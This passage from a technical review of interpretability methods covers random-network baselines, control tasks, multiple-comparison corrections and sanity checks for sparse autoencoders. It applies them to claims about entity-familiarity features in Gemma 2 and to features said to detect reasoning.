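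The objection matters less for comparing layers than for comparing methods, since Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to compare layers precisely because words are easier to identify in some layers than in others. But the prefix's failure on the random copy is weak evidence that it cannot memorize. A prefix works through the network, and Li and colleagues suggest that a random network may contain nothing it can use. On the trained network, which is the one of interest, the prefix learned the random tags better than either probe.

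### Random labels for positions

A control task tests only for the shortcut it is designed around. The obvious shortcut for a part-of-speech probe is the word's identity, but other probes have other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted the control task to a probe whose shortcut was position.

In one study, researchers had a model solve a problem step by step, producing a chain of thought. They then copied the activations at one token of the chain into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled the activations "recovering" if the second run now gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations. Across 25 tasks, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.84 on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. But activations from early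 in the chain recover the answer more often, so the probe might only be detecting the token's position in the chain.

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probes. For the first, all tokens at a given position in the chain shared one random label, so the probe could succeed only by identifying the position. Its average AUROC was 0.62. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among tokens at the same position. This preserved each position's true success rate, so a probe could still beat chance by learning those rates, but its average AUROC was only 0.55. Position therefore explains little of the 0.84. On one task, however, the real probe for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B failed, with an AUROC of 0.52, slightly below that of the first control.

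Shuffling labels within a position also breaks their link to the questions. The real probe could therefore beat this control by detecting that a question is easy, since easy questions presumably have more recovering tokens. Calculating the AUROC within each question would test this.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional content. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of p < 0.05, about one in twenty tests comes out significant even when there is no real effect.

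Searching a large dictionary of features carries the same risk. Suppose a researcher compares 100 concept inputs with 100 control inputs on 73,728 features, all unrelated to the concept. If the scores are normally distributed and the features independent, the d values will vary around 0 with a standard deviation of √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14. The highest of 73,728 such values is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the best feature will have a d of about 0.6, a "medium" effect by Cohen's convention. On new inputs, the same feature would have a d of around 0.

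*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the salmon result with a copy of BERT that has random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and checked many directions in each layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Without a correction for multiple tests, some of the correlations were significant. A probe on the same activations also predicted the sentiment to some degree. Correcting for the number of tests removes the spurious correlations, but probes can still succeed on random networks because a random network gives each word a consistent vector. The average over a sentence therefore contains information about which words are in it, and words like "awful" predict a negative review.

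The paper therefore proposes to test a finding against random networks instead of against guessing:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Run the whole method on each copy, including training a new probe, and calculate the same score.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

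If 3 of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/101, the lowest possible value with 100 copies. p can fall below 0.05 only with at least 20 copies.

The researchers applied the test to three probes, using 100 random copies for each. For sentiment in BERT, probes on every layer beat guessing by a large margin, but none did significantly better than the random copies. The later layers came closer. For parts of speech, the effects shrank substantially when compared with the random copies, and only the middle layers remained significantly better. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia 160M, a small open research model. Here the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing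 the vectors through random layers reduced this to 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers beat the random layers by about 25 standard deviations, so the effect was smaller but still real.

These standard deviations describe how much the baseline scores vary, while Cohen's d uses the variation between inputs, so the two are not comparable. If the random copies all score almost the same, a tiny gain in accuracy can equal many standard deviations.

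The test measures what training added, so a layer can fail it and still contain the information. The *Dead Salmons* paper notes this about the layers that failed for parts of speech, since much of the information is already in the word vectors and survives random layers. A network can also pass the test because of a confound, if training made the confound easier to read. For example, a trained network could beat its random copies at separating cooking texts from other texts because it represents the word "oven" more clearly.

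Other null models serve different purposes. Shuffling the labels shows how well a method does through chance and overfitting, but it also destroys any link between the words and the labels, so it cannot detect a probe's reliance on particular words. Randomly rotating the activations mixes the neurons together while preserving the distances between inputs. This can test whether a finding depends on individual neurons, but it is useless as a control for a linear probe, which can do equally well after the rotation. Testing partly trained versions of a model can show when a result appears during training.

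### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each. One randomized all the weights, one randomized everything except the trained word vectors, and one used the model's weights from before training. Another version, which they called the control, kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with new random noise every time the word appeared.

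For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each. The same model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the label whether those tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the AUROCs of these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions, while the noise control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results.

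Many features in random networks detect a single word or part of a word, which may explain why these networks score so well. One fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the company name "Stark Raving Solutions". An untrained network can support such a feature as long as it gives "Stark" a consistent vector. The noise control supports this explanation, because scores fall sharply when fresh noise removes that consistency.

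A different measure did separate the trained and random versions. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The average spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. In random networks, features with a wider spread tended to have worse label scores. Some features in the trained network had both a wide spread and a good score, as one would expect of features for abstract concepts.

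Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average label score is not evidence that autoencoders find anything meaningful in trained models, not that they find nothing meaningful. Earlier results also limit the conclusion. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and a study of networks trained on chess games found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the rare patterns in language already correspond to meaning in the raw text, which need not be true of chess.

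### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

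- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, but its encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)
- The frozen encoder has random firing patterns, apart from a learned threshold, and its decoder learns.

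They report that these baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the feature that best separates a concept, such as positive sentiment. The editing score measures whether changing feature values can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

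Each of these comparisons uses whichever baseline did best on that measure. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on everything, as the results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B show:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
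| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These scores are easier to judge against a baseline that does nothing useful. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the frozen decoder's advantage over guessing is 87% of the trained autoencoder's. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit with no effect would also score about 0.5, close to the frozen decoder's 0.55. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, both trained and restricted autoencoders had editing scores between 0.48 and 0.53. None of them could edit much, so their similar scores are weak evidence that the restricted ones work as well as the trained ones.

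Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training three times and tested whether the full autoencoder was better than each restricted one. It was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. Three runs are too few to detect small differences reliably, so the differences in the other comparisons may also be real.

The most successful baselines are also less random than they sound. With either type of frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when features should fire, and the label and probing scores depend on this. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn useful directions. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to the direction of an unrelated concept, while a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. When the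 researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, which lowers that maximum to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so the result does not depend entirely on the decoder's ability to learn directions.

Only the frozen encoder has random firing patterns, and it did much worse on labels. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. These results suggest that good labels require learned firing patterns but not fully learned directions. If so, a good label is weak evidence that the model uses the feature's direction.

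Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders miss directions that are present. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoders on them. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. Failing to find a feature for a rare concept is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

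The researchers present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders and recommend training the restricted versions alongside any new type. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) build a random baseline into the score. Working with image models, they find the features that best match attributes people have marked in photos, such as a bird's striped belly, and calculate the F1-score of the match. A larger dictionary has more candidate features, so it gets better matches by chance. To correct for this, they run the same search on an untrained autoencoder and subtract its score.

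The same approach would work for a claim about a single feature. A researcher who picks the best of 73,728 features can run the same search on an untrained dictionary of the same size and compare the best feature from each. This accounts for luck in the search but not for confounds, such as the type of background in photos of striped birds. Klotz and colleagues therefore add a second test. They generate pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a solid and a striped belly, and check whether the matched features switch on or off as they should. They report that only their matching score and this paired test, among the measures they tried, reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

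## Features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2

A chatbot asked for the birth date of a player who does not exist may decline to answer or invent a date. Researchers call the invented answer a hallucination. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for features that might explain which happens. They report that some features in Google's Gemma 2 models fire when the model recognizes a person, film, city or song, and others fire when it does not. They suggest that the model may have a kind of self-knowledge, meaning internal representations of its own capabilities.

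Such a result could also arise by chance, because the search covered hundreds of thousands of features. Or the features might respond to how common a name is, because the names a model has facts about are usually the ones that appear most often in its training data.

### Choosing the two features

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labeled an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. Because the labels depend on the model's answers, a city could be labeled known for one model and unknown for another.

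The model may lack some facts about a name labelled "known". Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, built a similar dataset with a different scoring rule. Gemma 2 2B got at least one fact right and at least one wrong for 1,865 of their 3,669 entities.

Ferrando and colleagues then read the activations at the last token of each name, such as "Men" in "12 Angry Men", where earlier research had found that models gather information about the name. They used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, and gave every feature in every layer two separation scores, one for firing more on known entities and one for firing more on unknown ones. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), a later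 audit of the two top-ranked features in Gemma 2 2B, identifies them as feature 7957 in layer 13 for known entities and feature 11898 in layer 15 for unknown ones.

In the version they published in 2025, Ferrando and colleagues plot the separation scores but don't print their values. The axis labels go up to 0.5 for known-entity features and 0.8 for unknown-entity features. The scores rise until about layer 9 and then level off.

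On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B fired 53% of the time and the known-entity feature 6%. If these songs are typical of unknown songs, the unknown-entity feature's separation score for songs can be at most 0.53, even if it never fires on a known song, and its AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.53/2, or about 0.77. The paper describes such features as firing "almost exclusively" on one kind of entity, but a feature can do this and still miss nearly half the entities of that kind.

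### What the safeguards rule out

Ranking features by their lowest score removes those that work for only one type of entity. For example, a feature for professional basketball might fire on players Gemma has facts about and not on obscure ones, but it would score near zero on songs. The ranking cannot remove features that respond to a property shared by known players, films, cities and songs, such as being mentioned often.

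Ferrando and colleagues also excluded any feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. This rules out features for common properties of text, such as capital letters, that happen to differ between the two groups. On a separate sample of web text, the two chosen features fired on 0.6% and 0.5% of tokens.

The researchers split the entities into 50% for choosing features (the training portion), 10% for tuning and 40% for testing. This split guards against features that score well by chance, but only for results measured on the test portion. The researchers report their high separation scores on the training portion and use the test portion for later experiments such as steering.

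The new songs are therefore the main independent test of detection. The researchers did not use them to choose the features, and labeled them "unknown" based on release date instead of the model's answers. The pattern also held in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the unknown-entity feature fired on 55% and 76% of the songs, and the known-entity feature on 22% and 13%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the titles may have appeared in the training data. A bigger limitation is that a new song's title is usually also a rare string of words, so the test cannot distinguish a feature for missing knowledge from a feature for rare names.

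The paper's examples have the same limitation. The known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Each pair is close to a matched control because the names differ by only a letter or a word, but the real name is always the more common string.

Ferrando and colleagues directly tested one confound. Well-known titles are easier to predict word by word, so the features might only track how predictable each token is. On web text, the correlation between a feature's activation and the probability the model had given the token was 0.067 for the known-entity feature and about 0 for the unknown-entity feature, and they call both correlations negligible.

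A small correlation means little for a feature that rarely fires, however. If a feature is either on or off and fires on a share q of tokens, then

r = D × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation, and D is the gap in average predictability between the tokens on which the feature fires and all other tokens, in standard deviations. With q = 0.006, the square root is 0.077, so a correlation of 0.067 corresponds to a D of about 0.9, which is large by Cohen's convention. The known-entity feature probably fires on unusually predictable tokens. The result for the unknown-entity feature is more reassuring, although the paper reports that it tends to fire on tokens that are somewhat less predictable than average.

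### How far luck can raise a score

As with the dead salmon, a search through many useless features will turn up one that looks good. To see how good, suppose a researcher tests 16,384 features, the size of a standard Gemma Scope dictionary for one layer, on 100 known and 100 unknown names, and that none of the features has any real relation to the labels:

1. Let each feature's scores have a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 scores then has a variance of 1/100, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 1/100 + 1/100. Its standard deviation is √0.02 = 0.141. Because the scores have a standard deviation of 1, this difference is also Cohen's d.
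2. A single feature's d stays below z of these standard deviations with probability Φ(z). If the features are independent, all 16,384 stay below it with probability Φ(z) multiplied by itself 16,384 times.
3. That probability is one half when z is 3.93, so the best feature is as likely to land above 3.93 standard deviations as below.
4. The best d is therefore typically 3.93 × 0.141 = 0.56.

The same calculation applies to the separation score. If every feature fires on half of all names, each name contributes 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference between the two firing rates has a standard deviation of √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.071. The highest score among 16,384 features is typically 3.93 standard deviations above zero, or 3.93 × 0.071 = 0.28.

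Both figures are calculated as if the features were independent and the differences followed a bell curve. Real features overlap, so a dictionary behaves like a smaller number of independent features and the best score is somewhat lower. Firing half the time is also the worst case for the separation score. If the features fired on 5% of names, the formula would give about 0.12, although the bell curve is a poor approximation for rare events.

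The best score a feature reaches by chance depends far more on the number of names than on the number of features. Searching all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B instead of one increases the number of features from 16,384 to 425,984, but raises the best chance score only from 0.28 to 0.33. With all 26 layers, using 1,000 names per group instead of 100 lowers it to 0.10.

Taking the lowest score across four types helps even more, because a useless feature would have to score well by chance in all four. If the types are independent, the probability that it exceeds a given z in every type is (1 − Φ(z))⁴. The best of 425,984 useless features would then typically reach a z of only 1.80, which corresponds to a lowest score of 0.13 with 100 names per group in each type, or 0.04 with 1,000. Ferrando and colleagues had thousands of entities of each type, so luck is not a plausible explanation for scores as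 high as those on their charts. Luck is a plausible explanation for scores that high in the many feature searches that use a few hundred inputs of a single type.

### Fresh data, permutations and knockoffs

The simplest remedy is to choose a feature on one set of inputs and report its score on another. This removes the part of the chosen feature's score that was due to luck, whether or not the feature is really related to the labels.

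When there is too little data to split, the researcher can use a permutation test, shuffling the labels many times and recording the best score from the whole search each time. Shuffling the labels preserves the correlations between features, so the test does not need to assume that the features are independent.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) used such a test on four Polish language models. The study had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names for each of four types (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity was in each layer and reported the best layer. With 42 names per group, a single measure chosen in advance would exceed an AUROC of about 0.6 by chance 5% of the time. Choosing the best layer again after every shuffle raised this threshold to between 0.70 and 0.74, so an AUROC of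 0.7 would have been compatible with no effect. The real scores for famous against invented names were 0.95 to 1.00.

A researcher searching for many features instead of one can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless features among those selected. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features. Each knockoff is generated randomly, without using the labels, and has the same correlations with the other features as its original. A classifier then takes all the originals and knockoffs as input. Each feature's score, W, is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

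If a feature has no real relation to the label, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with a W of −t or less is thus an estimate of how many useless features have a W of t or more. The method selects all features with a W of at least t, where t is the lowest value that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept. Enkhbayar applied this to 512 very active features of the small model Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and a q of 0.1. The method selected 129 features as related to whether a review was positive.

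The guarantee is only approximate, because the procedure for making knockoffs assumed that activations are normally distributed. The classifier may also ignore a relevant feature if a similar one provides the same information, so Enkhbayar's description of the other 75% of features as noise is not justified.

The paper reports a d of 1.79 between the W scores of selected and rejected features as a sign of clear separation. But the method selected features for their high W, so a large gap was certain and the effect size is uninformative. If the scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the top quarter would differ from the rest by a d of about 2.7, calculated in the same way.

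### Familiar names or known facts

Name frequency is harder to rule out as an explanation than chance. A model tends to learn more facts about names that appear often in its training data, so a feature that tracked only how familiar a name is would also do well on the test that Ferrando and colleagues used.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compared internal signals with a measure of popularity. Of the 12,293 answers they collected from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were correct. They sorted the errors by how much the model's prediction changed when they blocked its access to the name. In 7,381 cases it changed little, as when the model guesses a birthplace for an obscure person. In the other 1,406 it changed a lot, as when the model answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name.

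The table shows how well five scores separated each kind of error from correct answers, as AUROCs.

| Score | Errors that barely depend on the name | Errors that depend on the name |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

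Page views, which require no access to the model, do almost as well as the probes on the first kind of error. On the second kind, page views don't help and the probes are not much better. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. Part of the difference between the columns arises because the researchers used an internal measurement to define the two kinds of error. The comparison between probes and page views does not depend on this. Ferrando and colleagues did not report a page-view baseline. Many of their unknown entities are probably obscure, because they classed an entity as unknown when every answer about it was wrong.

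The Polish study shows that a model can have a strong familiarity signal without reliable knowledge. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly. Under strict grading, it gave consistently correct one-sentence answers for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest model did so for 19. Lenient grading raised these numbers to 6 and 33. The signal also separated famous names from obscure real ones, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00, so the odd spelling of invented names does not fully explain it.

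Brzezinka (2026) followed up with *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, which tested whether familiarity comes in degrees. It used 1,200 real Polish names, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia traffic, and 240 invented ones. A probe's familiarity score correlated with page views at 0.57 in the largest Bielik model, which was built for Polish, but at only 0.09 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.11 in Qwen3 14B. Probes in those two models still separated real names from invented ones.

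Two models that received extra training on Polish text provide the best evidence that this gradation is caused by how often a model has seen a name. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other, with no change in architecture or size.

The familiarity score still helped to predict wrong answers after Brzezinka adjusted for page views and type of entity, with p-values of 0.013 for Bielik and below 0.001 for Qwen3, so popularity may not fully explain the link. But page views measure current interest among readers, which is only a rough guide to how often a name appeared in training text, so the remaining signal could be frequency that page views miss. Spelling also helps to distinguish real names from invented ones. A classifier that saw only the letters of a name separated the two with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the probes.

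To separate familiarity from self-knowledge, a researcher needs cases where a name's fame doesn't match how well the model recalls facts about it. Tamoyan and colleagues compared facts instead of names. They trained probes to predict whether a model would recall a particular fact, and on Gemma 2 2B the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 82%, against a baseline of 51%. Probes on Pythia 70M were also 82% accurate, but the baseline there was 82% and the AUROC was 0.55. The Gemma result is closer to self-knowledge than a result about names, but the probes could have learned that some kinds of fact are easier to recall than others, or that facts about famous entities are easier. A better test would compare facts of the same kind about equally famous entities.

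Another approach is to compare models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models which of two names they recognized better. A model's rankings had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely a panel of models recognized the names. Among names that the model demonstrably knew, the correlation with its own record was about 0. These results come from models' statements, not their activations, so they don't show what the Gemma features respond to. But the same comparison would work for features. If a feature tracks self-knowledge, it should fire differently in two models that have different facts about the same equally famous names.

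Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish right from wrong answers before the model gives them. In Gemma 2B, the best one had an AUROC of 0.73 on test questions, and it fires on text about undisclosed information, such as "His condition was not disclosed". Whether an answer is right is closer to self-knowledge than whether a name is known, but wrong answers are more common for unfamiliar names, so name familiarity is still a confound. The labels "familiar name" and "unfamiliar name" fit the evidence for the two features chosen on names as well as "known" and "unknown" do, and they assume less about what the features represent.

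### Steering against random features

To test whether the model uses the two features, Ferrando and colleagues steered it, which means they added a feature's direction to its activations while it ran. They did this on 100 test questions about unknown entities, at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction.

Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Steering with the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it led the model to invent a birth date for a player who does not exist. In Llama 3.1 8B, the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

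A large enough push in any direction might disrupt a model, so the researchers repeated the steering with ten random features at the same layer and strength. They plot the average refusal rate for these controls but do not give the number. They give figures for a related test on attention, which lets later tokens draw information from earlier ones. Steering with the known-entity feature increased attention to the name significantly more than each of ten random features did in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten did in Llama. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced attention more than nine of the ten random features did in Gemma 2 2B and more than all ten did in Llama, but it outdid only one of the ten in Gemma 2 9B.

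With only ten controls, even a feature that beats them all has a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09, by the formula used for random networks. The paper's significance tests compare the chosen feature with one random feature at a time over 100 prompts. They can show that the two features differ, but not that the chosen one is unusual among the thousands in the dictionary.

The steering vector was also about twice as long as the model's own activations at those layers, so it may have put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. The paper shows the effect of increasing the strength on a question about Leo Barnhorst, a player about whom Gemma has no facts. Without steering, the model answered that he was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200 to 400, it answered that it had no information. At 500, within the range used in the experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player, and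 at 1,200 the output began with a stray word fragment.

Removing a direction comes closer to testing what the model normally does. Ferrando and colleagues edited the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This suggests that the chat model relies on the direction when it declines to answer. The chart doesn't show the effect of removing random directions, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to this direction.

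Random directions can also fail as controls because they disrupt the model's output too much. Brzezinka steered Gemma 4 12B along a direction from unfamiliar to famous athletes. Steering toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%, and steering toward "famous" cut refusals about unfamiliar ones from 73% to 0%. Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal, but at the strengths where steering had its full effect, they made all of the output incoherent. Because incoherent output can't show a refusal, these controls provide little evidence about whether other meaningful directions would cause refusals. A direction from athletes to writers, for example, would be a harder test.

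Steering results also depend on when the model tends to refuse. Without steering, Gemma 4 declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people but 3% of questions about cities. The other three models in that comparison never declined, even though probes could decode familiarity from their activations.

The refusals are good evidence that the unknown-entity direction affects Gemma 2's behavior, which a separation score could not show. They do not establish what the direction encodes, because a direction for unfamiliar names, missing facts, or the phrase "I don't have access to that information" could make the model decline.

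### Readable information that the model does not use

Patching is a gentler intervention than steering. The researcher replaces a feature's activation with its value from another input and measures how much the output changes. Because the new value comes from a real input, it stays within the feature's normal range.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* used patching to compare what a probe can read from a network with what the network uses. The network was a small forecaster of implied volatility (the size of future price swings that option prices imply), not a language model. This setting is useful because the relevant quantities are known in advance. The usual analysis found five groups of features that appeared consistently across training runs. They corresponded to interest rates, the price of the underlying fund, two past properties of the volatility curve,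 and moneyness (how far an option's agreed price is from the current market price). Probes could predict four quantities other than moneyness from the features, explaining 27% to 49% of their variation on new data.

The study then patched each feature and compared the effect with that of random features from the same autoencoder. The moneyness group had 4.49 times the effect of its random baseline (p < 0.001). The other four groups had no more effect than random features, even though probes could decode several of the same quantities. One interaction, between moneyness and the past slope of the volatility curve, also exceeded a baseline of 300 random feature pairs (p = 0.03).

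The four groups that matched the baseline may still have an effect, because random features in a trained autoencoder also carry information that the network uses. The result shows only that these groups were no more important than typical features. Whether the gap is as wide in language models is an open question. A comparable test for the two Gemma features would swap their activations between prompts about known and unknown names, then compare the change in refusals with the change from swapping hundreds of other features that fire about as often.

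## Features said to detect reasoning

Ferrando and colleagues could label a name as known or unknown by checking the model's answers against a database. Researchers have no such check for reasoning, so they usually start from text that looks like reasoning. Reasoning models write a lot of it in their chains of thought, where they may try an approach, doubt it and start again before answering. In 2025, several groups reported components that encode parts of this process. But chains of thought also use words like "wait", "first" and "so" unusually often. A component that detects these words will score higher on chains of thought than on most other text, even if it has nothing to do with reasoning.

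### The 2025 claims

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, which first appeared in 2025, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama 8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model, R1. They began by comparing R1's chains of thought with ordinary written solutions to the same problems, and picked ten words that suggest doubt or reflection and are more common in the chains. AIRI, the team's institute in Moscow, gives "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples of such words.

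Galichin and colleagues then scored 65,536 features. The score is a feature's share of all feature activation near the ten words (from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it), minus its share everywhere else. A penalty lowers the score of features that respond to only one or two of the words. They read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration of alternatives, or reflection. A feature that detects hedging words in general could do well at every stage.

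In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used directions instead of autoencoder features. They had GPT-4o label the parts of 500 chains of thought by behavior, such as expressing uncertainty or backtracking (dropping one approach for another). They computed a direction for each behavior by subtracting the average activation over the whole dataset from the average over the passages with that label. Both averages come from chains of thought, so the direction cannot simply separate chains of thought from other text.

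The backtracking direction could still reflect particular words. In Venhoff and colleagues' sample annotation, the only passage labeled as backtracking begins with "Wait". They did avoid the early layers of their Llama model, where the directions closely resembled the vectors of individual tokens. Adding the backtracking direction made the models backtrack more, but this was again measured by GPT-4o's labels, so a model that only wrote "Wait" more often might have gotten the same result. *Under the hood of a reasoning model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports autoencoder features for backtracking in the full R1 model.

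Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, gave small Pythia models the same school math problems with two prompts, one that included three examples solved step by step and one that had only the problem. They found the features that differed most between the two runs and copied their values from the run with examples into the run without them. In Pythia 2.8B, this made the correct answer more probable, but copying randomly chosen features often helped more.

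Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many features. Their result also means that a large difference in a feature's activation between the two prompts is a poor guide to whether that feature matters. The prompts differ in length and number of math problems as well as in reasoning, so a closer control would have kept the three examples and their answers but left out the reasoning steps.

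### Selecting candidates by effect size

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features said to detect reasoning respond to reasoning or only to the wording typical of it. They produced text with that wording but no reasoning, and text with reasoning but different wording.

They first selected candidate features in the usual way:

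1. Take 1,000 chains of thought and 1,000 passages from the Pile, and cut each to 64 tokens.
2. Record each feature's highest activation in each text. A feature that fires at 2, 0 and 9 on three tokens gets a score of 9.
3. Calculate Cohen's d between the chains and the passages for every feature.
4. Keep the 100 features with the highest d.

They did this in 22 configurations, which differ in the model, the layer, the source of the chains or, in two cases, the measure used for ranking. One configuration had only 78 features that met the minimum standards. The chains come from either s1K-1.1, which contains difficult math problems, or General Inquiry, which covers a wider range of topics. The main results come from 14 configurations, which use two Gemma 3 models and the DeepSeek version of Llama with Galichin's autoencoder.

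In the main table, the mean d of the top 100 features ranges from 0.675 to 1.043. These effects are medium to large by Cohen's convention and too high to be luck, since the best of 16,384 useless features would typically reach only about 0.18. But the features are not good detectors even of text that looks like reasoning. When Ma and colleagues ranked features by AUROC in one configuration, the top 100 had a mean AUROC of 0.667, so on average a feature scored a chain of thought above a web passage only about two times in three.

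Two steps of the procedure favor features that respond to wording. Each text is scored by its highest activation, so one word is enough to give it a high score. The chains are also cut to 64 tokens, which leaves mostly their openings, where models tend to restate the question and announce a plan. A feature that detects a contradiction halfway through a proof would rarely activate on these excerpts.

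The top features also depend heavily on the source of the chains. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both sources. A feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both.

### Token injection

Ma and colleagues created text with the wording of reasoning but no reasoning. They found the tokens that activate each feature most strongly, on average, in the chains of thought, inserted a few of them into each of 500 web passages, and calculated d between the passages with and without the insertion. They tried eight strategies, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting two- or three-token phrases, and kept the largest d for each feature. Most strategies added three tokens to a 64-token passage.

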